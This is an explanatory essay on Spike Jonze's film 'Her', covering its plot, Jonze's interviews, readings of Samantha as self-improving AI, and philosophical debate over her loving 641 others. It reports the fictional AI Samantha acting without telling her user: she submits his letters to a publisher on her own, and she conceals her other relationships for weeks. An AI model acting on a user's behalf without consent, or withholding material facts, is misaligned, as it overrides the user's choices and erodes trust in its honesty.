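# How Spike Jonze's "Her" depicts an AI outgrowing its human companion

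## The film, its story and what Jonze said about it

Spike Jonze wrote and directed *Her*, a 2013 American science fiction romance about a man who falls in love with a piece of software. It was his fourth feature and the first he wrote alone, and it won him the Academy Award for Best Original Screenplay. Joaquin Phoenix plays the man, Theodore Twombly, and Scarlett Johansson voices the software, Samantha, who never has a face or a body. Samantha is an "operating system", or OS, which in the film means a conscious, artificially intelligent companion that people buy, talk to through an earpiece and carry in a shirt pocket.

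Samantha starts by sorting Theodore's email and ends by leaving the human world with every other OS. People who think about advanced AI have taken a strong interest in that arc, apparently more than Jonze did.

### The plot

Jonze's 2011 screenplay for *Her* is set in a slightly future Los Angeles, where Theodore writes love letters and thank-you notes for strangers. He is lonely, and he has put off signing his divorce papers for months. After seeing an advertisement, he buys OS One, which names itself Samantha. She tidies his files, proofreads his letters, laughs at his jokes and talks him into a blind date, which goes badly. That night he and Samantha talk each other through something like sex, and a romance begins.

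Theodore's old friend Amy has split from her husband, Charles, and befriended Ellie, an OS he left behind. Amy is happy for Theodore, but his wife, Catherine, is not. When they meet to sign the divorce papers, she tells him he can't handle real emotions. Afterwards he becomes distant with Samantha. She recruits a young woman, Isabella, to act as her body, but the evening ends in tears. Theodore and Samantha fight, then make up.

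By now Samantha is changing fast. On holiday in a snowbound cabin, she introduces Theodore to an OS version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts, then asks to go on talking to Watts without words. Later she disappears from Theodore's device without warning, and he runs through the streets in a panic. When she comes back, he learns that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards she tells him that all the OSes are leaving for somewhere she can't explain. They say goodbye. Theodore sends Catherine a letter of apology, this time in his own name, and knocks on Amy's door. Ellie has gone too. Theodore and Amy climb to the roof and watch the sun rise over the city.

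The script, whose title page is dated 2011, doesn't match the finished film word for word. Samantha Morton spoke the AI's lines into Phoenix's ear during the shoot, and Jonze replaced her with Johansson while he was editing. In Monks Kaufman's *Spike Jonze* (2014), an interview for the magazine Little White Lies, he says that he and his editors rewrite dialogue all the time, especially for a character who is all voiceover. Most of the visible changes are small. In the script, Catherine tells a waitress that Theodore "couldn't handle me so he wanted to put me on Prozac"; The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* quotes the film's version without "couldn't handle me". Some arguments about Samantha depend on a phrase or two, so it matters which version is quoted. Dialogue in this report comes from the screenplay unless otherwise noted.

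### How Samantha arrives

Theodore first sees the product advertised on hundred-foot screens in a subway tunnel. An older man's soothing voice asks viewers who they are and where they are going, then announces the first artificially intelligent operating system. "It's not just an operating system," the voice promises, "it's a consciousness."

The advertisement is sales copy, and nobody in the story checks its claim. Samantha herself has doubts. After the blind date she confesses that she was proud of her feelings, then had the "terrible thought" that they might be "just programming". Theodore can only answer that she feels real to him. Jonze's stage directions describe her without qualification as touched, hurt, anxious and heavy-hearted, the same terms they use for the humans. Stage directions are partly notes to an actress, but Jonze also described the character to an interviewer as "a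 fully formed consciousness". It is therefore safest to take the advertisement as true within the fiction.

Installation takes only a few questions. A clumsy text-reading voice asks Theodore whether he is social or anti-social, remarks that he sounds hesitant, and asks if he would like a male or a female voice. Then it asks about his relationship with his mother. He is complaining that her reactions are usually about herself when the voice cuts him off, thanks him and starts his "individualized" system. The computer hums at a rising pitch, and a cheerful young woman's voice says hello.

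Theodore asks whether she has a name. She says it is Samantha, and that she gave it to herself just now. When she heard the question, she decided that she needed a name, read a book called *How to Name Your Baby* and picked the one she liked best out of 180,000, all in two hundredths of a second. So she already reads far faster than any human before she has done anything for him. In other respects she is a beginner. When Theodore laughs at one of her remarks, she has to ask whether it was funny, and she is delighted to hear that it was.

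A moment later, Samantha gives the nearest thing in the script to a technical explanation of how she works. She sums it up as "intuition" and says that her "DNA" comes from "the millions of personalities of all the programmers who wrote me", but that "what makes me me is my ability to grow through my experiences". She adds that she is evolving at every moment, "just like you". She is describing a rather human kind of learning, and doesn't yet mention rewriting her own software. Jonze pictured her in much the same way. In an NPR interview carried by GBH (2013), a Boston public broadcaster, he recalls explaining to Johansson that the character is new to the world and hasn't yet learned her fears and insecurities.

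Theodore objects that she seems like a person but is only a voice in a computer. She replies that she can see how "the limited perspective of an un-artificial mind" might take it that way, and that he'll get used to it. He laughs. Then she asks how she can help, and they start sorting his email. She thinks about 86 of his several thousand old messages are funny enough to keep.

### Where the idea came from

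The first idea for the film came from a chatbot that anyone could message, which Jonze read about online around ten years earlier. He told Monks Kaufman that it might have been Alicebot, a program that matched what the user typed against stored patterns and sent back a ready-made reply. After some small talk, he asked it why it was so fat, and it answered that this wasn't a very nice thing to say. The banter gave him a buzz for the first 20 seconds or so, but in The Guardian's *Spike Jonze on Jackass, Scarlett Johansson's erotic voice and techno love* (2013), he said the buzz lasted "a couple of minutes". In both accounts, he then started to notice the program's flaws. In *Her* (2014), an interview for the Australian broadcaster SBS, he said it was "parroting things it had heard".

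Jonze did nothing with this idea for a couple of years. He returned to it when he thought of a man having a relationship with such a thing if it really were conscious, which he told SBS he used as a way to write a love story. In Monks Kaufman's interview, he said that until he thought of it as a relationship movie, the idea was a paragraph that would have sat on his hard drive forever. His short film about robots in love, *I'm Here* (2010), served as a kind of sketch. He also borrowed a method from the screenwriter Charlie Kaufman, who had tried to put everything he was thinking and feeling at the time into the script of *Synecdoche, New York*. Jonze did the same with *Her*, and he told SBS that feelings about relationships or technology often contradict each other, so the film may not hold one consistent view of either.

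Writers often also link the film to Jonze's divorce from the director Sofia Coppola in 2003. It's a natural guess, since Theodore spends most of the film failing to get over a marriage. Mottram's *Spike Jonze interview* (2014), a profile in The Independent, raises the possibility that Theodore is a self-portrait, and The Ringer reports the connection as speculation. When Monks Kaufman asked Jonze what the film was about and why he made it, he said that an honest answer would be too personal.

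There is even less evidence that Jonze drew on serious writing about AI. Mottram reports that his research included watching TED talks on new technology and reading Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist best known for predicting that machines will overtake human intelligence. Kurzweil's ideas look like an obvious model for the last third of the film, but Mottram names no book and no idea that Jonze took from one. Popular Science's *Her Is the Smartest Movie About Artificial Intelligence In Years* adds that Jonze consulted no computer scientists while writing and claimed no special insight into the future of machine intelligence, saying, "What do I know?" Kurzweil may well have given him the outline of an AI that leaves people behind, but nothing in these sources suggests that Jonze set out to dramatise a forecast.

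### "A relationship movie"

Jonze has consistently described "Her" as a film about relationships. He told The Guardian in 2013 that he wanted to make "a moving relationship movie". In a New York Times interview the same year, quoted by The Ringer, he granted that technology can bring people closer or push them apart, but said "that's not what this movie is about". He said it was about the longing to connect and the fear of intimacy. When NPR's interviewer pressed him on the larger themes, he complained that intellectual questions were "only half the story" and that she was editing out half of her own reaction.

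Jonze lost patience with the BBC's Emily Maitlis after she described *Her* as a film about falling in love with your software. Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* recounts the exchange, in which he insisted that "it's not a movie about technology and society," said that technology was the setting, and kept demanding to know whether the film had moved her.

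A Popular Science writer noticed that Samantha grows far beyond her owner and reads his private data but never turns sinister, and asked Jonze whether he had deliberately avoided any hint of the evil robot. "Not really," Jonze answered; he had been thinking of it as a film about a relationship. By his own account, then, the feature that AI commentators praise most often, a vastly capable machine with no wish to conquer anyone, was a by-product of telling a love story. The writer still claimed the film for "team robot" and called its intelligence about AI "a happy accident".

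Jonze's account calls for some caution, since directors on an awards campaign have reasons to prefer "love story" to "science fiction". Grantland found it a little naive to insist that *Her* contains no commentary on technology, and Jonze doesn't always insist on it. He told The Guardian that "a lot of large conceptual ideas" hold the film up, and he conceded to NPR that it touches on the way people live now. His claim is really about emphasis. Whatever he intended, the script includes Samantha's conversations with thousands of others and the AIs' mass departure.

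But he was still giving the same answer in June 2026, when he had no film to promote, at a New York conference held by Replit, a company that makes AI coding tools. He said it is awkward when people compliment him on the "incredible user interface" he invented. According to Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design* (2026), he repeated that the film is less about technology than about relationships and intimacy. He said he had wanted the audience to feel that Samantha had autonomy, and that today's chatbots are similar only on the surface. "AIs that pretend to be human are, you know, manipulative," he said, and children need to grow up knowing that these very convincing, very useful things are still "an incredible system of pattern recognition". He isn't against using AI, and had recently animated about half a minute of a short film with it.

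The script supports the remark about autonomy by showing that OSes can refuse their users. Amy knows a man whose OS keeps turning down his advances, and a woman in her office is dating an OS that belongs to somebody else. Theodore has read that romances with OSes are statistically rare. The setup questions do suggest a different reading, which The Ringer adopts, that Samantha is a made-to-order girlfriend whose entire purpose is to serve Theodore.

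Jonze's view of real chatbots has also changed little. He saw the one he came across in the early 2000s as parroting, and he sees those of 2026 as recognising patterns. Samantha was his answer to a "what if" about a mind that was really there, not a prediction of where chatbots would lead. He doesn't call her a superintelligence or offer her as a forecast in any of these interviews. Most readings of *Her* as a theory of AI come from other people.

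### The terms those readings use

Commentators discuss the film using terms its characters don't use. A **superintelligence** is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so speed at one task, such as reading baby-name books, isn't enough. **Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which an AI improves itself and so becomes better at making the next improvement.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for where that process might lead. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an **intelligence explosion**, a very fast rise in ability that leaves human intelligence far behind. Self-improvement might not lead to an explosion, since each round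 might be harder than the last and progress might slow or stop. People could also, in principle, build a superintelligence themselves, step by step.

The **singularity** is the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Popular Science credits Kurzweil with popularising the idea and describes the end of *Her* as the film's "version of the Singularity". Neither this word nor the other three terms appear in the screenplay. The closest term Samantha uses is "hyper-intelligent", which she applies to Alan Watts.

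## Samantha's growth and the idea of recursive self-improvement

For most of the screenplay, Samantha grows up much as a person might. She reads, tries things, gets her feelings hurt and thinks about it afterwards. The event that best fits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is a software upgrade she helps write, which comes on page 97 of 105.

### From email to the physics book club

Samantha's first jobs are clerical. She cuts down Theodore's email, sorts his contacts and, at his request, checks his letters for spelling and grammar. She also changes some phrases in the more impressionistic letters, and worries that she has messed them up because she is "not much of a poet". Later she starts drawing and composing music. By the time they take the train to the cabin, she has also picked out the best of his old letters, arranged them as a book and sent it to a publisher in his name, without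 telling him. The publisher accepts it and remarks on how well the selection flows.

Samantha also studies people. Theodore wakes before dawn one day and finds her reading advice columns because she wants to be as complicated as the people in them. Later, on a crowded promenade, he asks her to describe a couple sitting with two children. She gives the man's rough age and build, and notices that the woman seems to love the kids. Theodore sees that the man is a little formal with the children, guesses that they aren't his, and invents a romantic history for the couple. Samantha admires this, then confesses that while he was talking she was imagining walking next to him in a body with an itch on its back. When he tells her there is a lot more to her than he thought, she says she knows, and that she is "becoming much more than what they programmed."

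Samantha's makers designed her to grow through experience, so they more or less intended her to outgrow her original program. Out of context, that growth can sound like software breaking its limits.

The same idea frightens her after the blind date, when she wonders whether her feelings are "just programming". She came to this fear after noticing that she was annoyed, getting excited about being annoyed, and then feeling proud of having her own feelings. By this point she is observing her own mind and reacting to what she finds.

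On the morning after they first have sex, Samantha tells Theodore that he helped her discover her "ability to want". She could want things before then. She had wanted to be complicated, and the night before she had listed "things I want" among her feelings. But her desire is now broader, to learn "everything about everything", and it isn't about him. When he warns her that he can't commit to anything, she laughs, because she thought they were discussing what she wanted.

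For a while, Samantha wants a body. When Theodore's four-year-old goddaughter asks why she lives inside a computer, she answers, "I have no choice, that's my home." Not having a body bothers her most when Theodore arranges to meet Catherine, who is beautiful, successful and physically present. To deal with this, Samantha joins a physics book club. She tells Theodore that they are both made of matter, all of it 13 billion years old, which makes her feel as if they are "under the same blanket". He is still hurt from his lunch with Catherine and hardly listens. After the disastrous evening with Isabella and the fight that follows, Samantha tells him she is done trying to be anything other than what she is.

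Samantha used to worry about having no body, but at the picnic on Catalina Island she tells Theodore, his colleague Paul and Paul's girlfriend, Tatiana, that she now loves it, because she is growing in a way that a physical form wouldn't allow. "I can be anywhere and everywhere simultaneously," she says, and she isn't stuck in a body "that's inevitably going to die". Paul says "Yikes." Samantha is mortified and apologises, and Paul assures her that they are "just dumb humans". Theodore had laughed when she teased him about his "un-artificial mind" on her first day. He laughs again at the picnic, but in the stage direction he looks a little uncertain.

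### Alan Watts in the cabin

In the snowbound cabin, Theodore wakes to find that Samantha has been talking to Alan Watts, whom she has just met. Theodore vaguely recognizes the name.

Watts was a real person, born in England in 1915. As a teenager he found ordinary religion "grim and maudlin" and turned to mystical traditions, according to Elephant Journal, which names Brian Cox as his voice in the film. He later did much to popularise Buddhism in the United States. Barker's *"Disembedded Buddhism" in a Techno-Global Cosmology* describes how he joined California's counterculture in the 1960s and gave lectures, many broadcast on the radio, that combined Buddhist teachings with modern subjects such as cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. These lectures make him a less random choice of mentor for a group of AIs than he first seems.

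Samantha explains that Alan Watts died in the 1970s, and that a group of OSes in Northern California "wrote a new version of him". They put all his writing, and everything else they knew about him, into an OS. Barker writes that Samantha helped with this work, but in the script she credits the Californian group.

The OSes worked from what Watts left behind, because his brain was long gone. This makes the new Watts different from an upload, which is a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. Kurzweil, who reviewed the film in *Our personal AI companions of the future*, pointed out that he had written about the same idea, an avatar of a dead person made from writings, other artifacts and people's memories. Mottram reported that Jonze read Kurzweil while preparing the film, so this may be the one place where the influence is visible, though Kurzweil doesn't claim it. Nobody in the cabin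 asks whether the new Watts is really Watts. When Samantha describes him as "hyper-intelligent", Theodore asks if that makes him almost as smart as Theodore, and she answers, "He's getting there."

Watts is charming. He has read Theodore's book of letters and finds it touching. When asked what he and Samantha have been discussing, he says they've been having "a few dozen conversations simultaneously", and the two of them laugh. Samantha says she keeps having feelings that nobody has ever felt before, so there are no words for them. Then she anxiously admits, "It feels like I'm changing faster now," and calls this unsettling. She passes on Watts's advice that nobody is the same as they were a moment ago and that trying to be is too painful, and Watts just says yes. Barker's transcript of the finished film has her lines here almost word for word.

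The advice scares Theodore, who had told Samantha earlier that the hard part of his marriage was growing without growing apart, or "changing without it scaring the other person". He asks if she finds it painful too. She tries to describe it, gives up, and asks whether he would mind if she communicated with Watts "post-verbally", meaning without human language. He says he doesn't mind, and that he was about to go for a walk anyway. For a moment he listens to a strange exchange of tones and static. Then he takes out his earpiece, and the next shots show him alone in the snow.

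Samantha asks Theodore's permission and explains that words have become frustrating, so she doesn't seem to be hiding anything. But this is the first time she has talked to someone in front of him in a way he couldn't follow even if he tried.

It is unclear how much Watts mattered to Jonze. In an interview for a Time profile, Jonze refused to answer questions he had heard before, so he and the journalist talked about Watts. The profile calls Watts's view that a false belief in permanence causes pain "a key tenet of the film", but this is the journalist's wording, and the profile quotes nothing Jonze said on the subject. *How to Be a Genuine Fake* (Smith, 2014) goes further, arguing that Watts's understanding of the self, and of how relationships go wrong, unifies the whole story. The scene is at least as much about a couple as about software. Watts tells Samantha not to fight change rather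 than giving her technical help with changing faster, and his advice is awkward for Theodore, who would like her to stay as she is.

### The upgrade "past matter"

Back home, Samantha wakes Theodore one night just to say that she loves him. Then, at lunch, he is struggling with a physics book of his own ("halfway through half of the first chapter") and calls her to joke about it, but his device shows "Operating System Not Found". She finally calls as he is running down the steps of a subway station.

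Samantha tells Theodore that she shut down to update her software and had emailed him so as not to interrupt his work. "We wrote an upgrade," she explains, and it lets them "move past matter" as what their minds run on. He asks who "we" are, and she says a group of OSes. He asks if it was her think tank group, which the film hasn't mentioned before, and she says it was a different one. Counting the Californian group that rebuilt Watts, at least two groups of OSes, and probably three, are working on projects.

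Nothing in computer science corresponds to this upgrade. Every known computer stores and changes information in some physical system, and even one that computed with light would need solid parts to steer the light. Samantha doesn't explain the upgrade, and Theodore doesn't ask about it because he has started to wonder who else she talks to. The line makes more sense as part of the romance than as technology, because Samantha had told Theodore that matter was what they had in common.

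### Four kinds of improvement

Whether all this amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on keeping apart several things that the phrase tends to run together.

Nearly all of Samantha's growth up to the Catalina picnic is learning from experience. She gets better at reading people and handling prose because she has encountered more of both. Children learn this way too, and a child who has learned to read will learn other things faster, but nobody calls that an intelligence explosion, because the child's brain still works much as it did before.

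The OSes do build another AI when they make Watts. This is close to the first step in I. J. Good's argument, where a machine designs a machine. But Good's argument requires the new machine to be the better designer, and the script doesn't establish whether Watts is. "Hyper-intelligent" could mean that he is cleverer than the living Watts, than any human or than the OSes who built him. Samantha says that she and Watts have been "working on some ideas together", but the only ones they mention concern feelings, and no character connects him with the upgrade.

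Samantha says outright that the OSes rewrite themselves with the upgrade. The "self" in this self-improvement is a group, since she installs code that she wrote with others.

To count as recursive, though, an improvement has to make the next one easier. The film would have to show at least two upgrades, with the second coming sooner or going further because the first made the OSes better at writing upgrades. It shows only one. The best evidence for a feedback loop is Samantha's remark that she is changing faster, but she makes it in the cabin, before the upgrade, so the upgrade can't be the cause. There may have been earlier upgrades that Theodore never noticed, or she may have been learning more each day because she was holding more conversations at once, which would be ordinary learning. When she later tells him that she has become many other things and "can't stop it", she is talking about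 whom she loves, although the words sound like a description of a runaway process.

All the OSes leave soon after the upgrade, which would fit an intelligence explosion or a single large jump equally well. The film shows an AI that learns and then rewrites its own software, and viewers hear that AIs have built another AI. The film doesn't show the loop that would make this process recursive, though it is reasonable to guess that it happens out of Theodore's hearing.

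### Evans's "hard takeoff"

When the film came out, Claire Evans called *Her* "a case study in Artificial Intelligence development" in Grantland's *A 'Flowers for Algernon' for the Digital Age*. Evans argues that once people switch on an AI with general intelligence, a superintelligence will soon follow, because "intelligence begets intelligence". Evans calls this jump a hard takeoff, the usual term for a rise so fast that people have little or no time to respond. Any machine with goals would want to improve its own programming, and to do that it would need a model of itself. Samantha seems to follow this path, as her interests move from Theodore's inbox to Theodore and then to her own nature.

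Samantha acquires goals, examines herself and helps to rewrite her software, in roughly the order the theory requires. But the script doesn't connect these steps. When Samantha examines herself, she looks at her feelings. For instance, she tells Theodore that she kept replaying his remark that she didn't know what it was like to lose someone, until she realised she had been telling herself a story in which she was inferior. That insight is emotionally useful, but it wouldn't help anyone edit source code. She also never says why the OSes wanted the upgrade.

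The comparison in the title has a similar gap. In the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, becomes a genius after an experimental procedure, falls in love with his teacher, Alice, and then outgrows her. Evans uses the comparison to show how briefly two such lovers can meet as equals, and it works very well for that. Charlie's gift fades, which gives him a second chance with Alice as he declines, while Samantha keeps growing. But other people raise Charlie's intelligence, so he isn't a model for a mind that raises its own.

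Evans also overstates the agreement among AI thinkers by saying they were "generally in consensus" on the hard takeoff. One of the best-known believers in the singularity thought that Samantha developed far too quickly.

### Kurzweil on the pace

Kurzweil liked *Her* and thought an AI as human as Samantha would be believable by 2029, but he called the speed of her later growth unrealistic, at least on his timeline. Under his law of accelerating returns, the theory that technology improves exponentially, an AI that reached human level in 2029 would then roughly double in capability each year. Samantha evolves "to a vast degree" in a story that seems to last about a year or less.

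His guess about the length of the story is reasonable. More than halfway through the film, Theodore says at lunch with Catherine that he has been seeing Samantha for "the last few months". Nobody gives a date after that, but nothing suggests that years go by.

As a rough calculation, suppose that Samantha starts with one conversation, with Theodore, and that her ability grows in proportion to the number she can hold at once. By the subway scene she is holding about 8,300, which takes roughly 13 doublings (13 doublings of 1 give 8,192). At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, she would need 13 years and would reach that number in about 2042. To fit the film's timing, her ability would have to double every four weeks.

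Real AI software has improved faster than one doubling a year, at least by one measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates from models' scores on many different tests that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, meaning they need about a sixth of the computing power for the same result. Multiplying by six five times gives 7,776, so at that rate Samantha would need about five years, which is much closer to the film's pace but still several times too slow.

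Conversations and efficiency are at best crude measures of ability. An AI could hold more conversations by running on more machines, without getting any cleverer, and it could become vastly cleverer while talking to one person. Samantha might also have been able to manage hundreds of conversations on her first day, when she read a whole book in two hundredths of a second, but had no reason to. The efficiency figure leaves out the effect of adding more computers. Kurzweil's objection still holds if growth stays at a roughly steady yearly rate, but a believer in an intelligence explosion would dispute that assumption.

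Some evidence on that point came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The twofold estimate is shaky, because the overall acceleration falls to about 1.4 when models from other labs are included, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the gains could compound very quickly as better models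 speed up the researchers who build the next ones. That process still involves human researchers, whereas Samantha mentions no humans in the group that wrote her upgrade.

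## Talking to 8,316 others and loving 641

Theodore finds out about the others after Samantha says that "we" wrote her upgrade. The pronoun makes him wonder what else she does while she is talking to him.

### The scene on the subway steps

In the screenplay, Theodore first asks Samantha whether she talks to anyone else while the two of them are talking. After a pause, she says yes. He asks if she is doing it right now, with "other people or OS's or anything", and she says yes again. He asks how many others, and she says 8,316. Theodore looks at the people passing him on the stairs, then asks whether she is in love with anyone else. Samantha hesitates, asks why he wants to know, and says she has been trying to figure out how to talk to him about this. He asks how many, and she says 641.

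Samantha never says how many of the 8,316 she talks to, or of the 641 she loves, are human. Theodore's question covers people, OSes and "anything", so the 8,316 could be mostly software. Retellings often lose this ambiguity. *This Endless Space between the Words* (Jollimore 2015), a philosophy paper on the limits of love in the film, calls both groups "people". The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* (2021) says she has over 8,000 relationships, 641 of them love affairs, and describes her lovers as "owners".

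Samantha is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and loves 641 others. Nothing in the scene makes the 641 a subset of the 8,316, since she could love someone who is asleep while she talks to the rest. Calling the 641 "love affairs" is also a guess, because she doesn't say whether any of them love her back. Jonze may well have imagined hundreds of human boyfriends and girlfriends, and Theodore's stare at the crowd suggests that he imagines them too.

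When Theodore asks Samantha when she began loving others, she answers, "Over the last few weeks." They had been together for months by then, so he seems to have been the only one she loved for most of the romance. She doesn't say when her conversations with the others began.

### The heart and the box

Theodore calls this insane, then says, "But you're mine." Samantha replies that she still is, but that she has become many other things too. She tells him that the heart "is not like a box that gets filled up", because it grows the more you love. She adds that she is different from him, so loving the others makes her love him more, not less.

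The first premise is familiar, and parents say much the same about a second child. The best defence of it is in Zavota's *Her and Philosophy*, an essay written as a letter from Samantha to Theodore after she has gone. Zavota's Samantha suggests that love may behave like temperature rather than weight. If you pour half of a 100-pound bucket of water into another bucket, each holds 50 pounds, but if the water was at 100 degrees, it stays at 100 degrees in both.

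That makes it plausible that Theodore loses nothing, but it doesn't support Samantha's claim that she loves him more, because pouring water out doesn't heat it. Each bucket also ends up with half the water. If love includes things that do divide, such as time and attention, Samantha could love him as warmly as before and still give him much less of both.

Her second premise is presumably meant to deal with this. A person's heart may expand, but the person still has one body and 24 hours a day. Samantha can hold thousands of conversations at once, so the time she gives others needn't come out of Theodore's. He hadn't noticed the others until she told him, which suggests he wasn't short of attention. She would have a good case if love required only attention.

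But the stranger Samantha's mind is, the less Theodore can understand her, and the less sure he can be that she means what he means by love. Even if she has enough attention for everyone she loves, love may still require exclusivity, shared vulnerability, or mutual understanding.

### Jollimore's case against her

Jollimore doubts that Samantha can love anyone, and he builds his case by conceding one point at a time, starting with consciousness. He denies that acting as if one has feelings proves consciousness, since a tape player hidden in a doll could make it cry for attention. But he admits that Samantha, who is far more sophisticated, might be conscious. He advises treating such a being decently in case it can suffer, but avoiding romance with it.

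Jollimore then supposes that Samantha is conscious and asks whether a mind without a body can have emotions. The psychologist William James thought that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. On that theory, Samantha couldn't feel anger, because she has no body. Jollimore eventually grants her emotions too, perhaps with something like the sensations people feel in a missing limb. So his objections to her loving 641 others are meant to hold even if she is conscious, as the advertisement claimed.

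Those objections draw heavily on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that romantic lovers want to form a "we", a shared identity that nobody can have with several people at once. Nozick also thought that a lover's well-being is tied to the beloved's, so that when something bad happens to one, it is bad for the other too. Jollimore argues that this can't be true of Samantha, because a wonderful day for Theodore has to be balanced against the good and bad days of all her other partners.

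This treats her happiness as an average, which is doubtful even for humans. A mother of five whose child is seriously ill isn't comforted much by the health of the other four. But Theodore and Samantha face very different risks. If they part, he loses the only person he is in love with, and she loses one of 642. He is also going to die, and she had cheerfully told his friends that she wasn't stuck in a body that would.

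Jollimore is more convincing about how much the two know of each other. Samantha has read Theodore's emails and watched him closely, while he has seen only a small part of her. She has been living "a great many secret lives". This is hard to dispute after Theodore learns by accident about more than eight thousand other conversations. Jollimore also says the gulf between them was always there. It may have been, but Samantha's other loves were only a few weeks old.

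He also answers the argument about the box by saying that lovers care about their share of a partner's attention at least as much as the amount. Many people happily love someone with below-average mental abilities, but they still want a large share of whatever attention that person has. He gives the example of a partner with a superhuman sex drive who promises to satisfy you and many others, which would not reassure most people who want sexual exclusivity. If Samantha divided her attention equally among everyone she was talking to, Theodore would get about 1/8,000 of it.

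Jollimore quotes Samantha's speech but leaves out "I'm different from you", the line that most directly challenges this argument. Among humans, a small share of someone's attention is usually also a small amount. A man who gives his wife one percent of his attention is ignoring her, so it is hard to tell whether she minds the small share or the small amount. The sex example separates the two, but sexual exclusivity may matter to people for reasons that have little to do with attention.

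Finally, Jollimore thinks an entity with Samantha's capacities could never experience being absorbed in one person. When a person is in love, thoughts of the beloved dominate the whole mind. Samantha's mind can't contain an ordinary lover's mind with a lot of spare capacity beside it. Jollimore compares this to having eyes in a ring around his head, which he writes would make his vision fundamentally different rather than add more to the vision he has now.

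That is a good reason to think her love is unlike Theodore's, though it could still be love. One line in the screenplay counts against "never". On their last afternoon, Theodore asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she answers, "No, just you." Apparently she can give one person her whole attention when she wants to. She also seems to think this matters to him, which concedes a little to his side of the argument.

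### Would defenders of non-exclusive love defend her?

In *But why Her?*, Ramirez, Clark and Gupta contrast Jollimore's point about attention with non-monogamous ideas of romance, citing a book by the philosopher Justin Clardy. They leave open whether any theory of love could accommodate 641 romances at once.

Clardy rejects much of what Jollimore takes from Nozick. In Overthink's *Non-Monogamous Love with Justin L. Clardy*, a podcast interview, he says he has never liked theories in which love merges two selves, and describes love as care and assistance through life. He also denies that being special means being the only one, since all the players on a team can be special to their coach. Samantha does well by these standards, because she got Theodore out of the house and got his letters published, and she may have done as much for the others.

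The team comparison works less well at this scale. Players generally know that they have teammates. Theodore couldn't name one of the 641.

In *The Distinctiveness of Polyamory*, Brunning answers the objection that people with several partners spread themselves too thin. He argues that partners can also add resources, because a larger group may have more money, time and emotional support to share. Theodore gets none of these benefits, since he has never met the others. Brunning also warns that the effect of extra relationships is "multiplicative not additive", because everyone has to come to terms with their partners' partners, talk through jealousy and fear, and keep checking in. Samantha could perhaps do this 642 times over, but Theodore has only his evenings, and her capacity doesn't give him any more time.

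The bigger problem is that Samantha didn't tell Theodore. Clardy's *Why It's OK to Not Be Monogamous* defends non-monogamy among "honest, informed and consenting adults", and Brunning treats honesty as the basic axiom of polyamory. Theodore was neither informed nor consenting. So even people who accept loving several partners at once have grounds to say that she wronged him, whether or not she is right that loving others doesn't lessen her love for him.

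Samantha's conduct is partly defensible. She tells Theodore that it "just started happening", that she didn't know how to tell him and that it has been making her anxious too. She stalls when he asks about love, but she doesn't lie. Theodore had also assumed they were exclusive, though as far as the script shows, they never agreed to it. Still, she kept this from him for a few weeks, which is a long time for someone who can read a book in a fraction of a second, and an honest conversation would have given him a choice.

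Theodore might reasonably have chosen to leave. The philosopher Kyle York, who has written a qualified defence of monogamy, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that it may preserve more intimacy, make commitment easier and make a relationship feel special. Someone could want exclusivity for these reasons without believing that love requires it. Theodore's line "You're mine or you're not mine" fairly states what he wants, even though it is a poor theory of love.

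### Whether she means it

If Samantha could hide her love for 641 others, perhaps she could also fake her distress. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* suggests something similar about her farewell, saying she expresses enough regret "to fool or convince" her human intimates that she feels real loss. It presumes she is telling all of them at the same time, and considers her much closer to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, than to a self-conscious mind.

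Samantha's lines alone can't rule out that she is faking her feelings, since a perfect actress would say the same things. But the stage directions treat her feelings as real here too, describing her as hesitant and having her swear "to herself" after she says the number. An AI that only wanted to keep Theodore happy could also have answered "no" when he asked if she loved anyone else, and he would never have known. Nor does she seem to be informing everyone at once, since she tells him at the farewell that she is talking only to him. The suspicion is more useful as a warning about persuasive machines in general than as an interpretation of Samantha.

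### One Samantha or thousands?

Jollimore and his opponents argue about how one Samantha divides herself. But she might be thousands of copies, each talking to one person. Theodore would then have a whole Samantha to himself and much less reason to be jealous.

Jonze seems to have written Samantha as a single mind rather than a set of copies. She immediately knows how many people she is talking to and how many she loves, and she worries about all her loves together. Her claim that loving others makes her love Theodore more also requires her feelings to carry over from one conversation to another. This evidence isn't conclusive, because copies that pooled their memories often enough would be hard to distinguish from a single mind. Samantha isn't the one program behind every customer's OS, though, since Amy's OS, Ellie, is a separate character.

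Jollimore worries that there may be no continuing Samantha. He imagines two boys at a birthday party, Dan, who ate some cake, and Bobby, whose mother didn't let him have any. Years later, both seem to remember eating it. Jollimore argues that Dan's memory is the real one because his body is continuous with the body of the boy who ate. Memory alone therefore can't make someone the same person over time. If different hardware runs Samantha on different days, she is more like a role that a series of actors play.

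Today's chatbots raise this problem in practice. Each one runs on a language model, a huge set of numbers that a company's computers use to produce text for millions of people. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that one chip can process many conversations in parallel, while a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then California. So a user isn't talking to any particular machine. It is also awkward to say that the user is talking to the model as a whole, because the model doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another.

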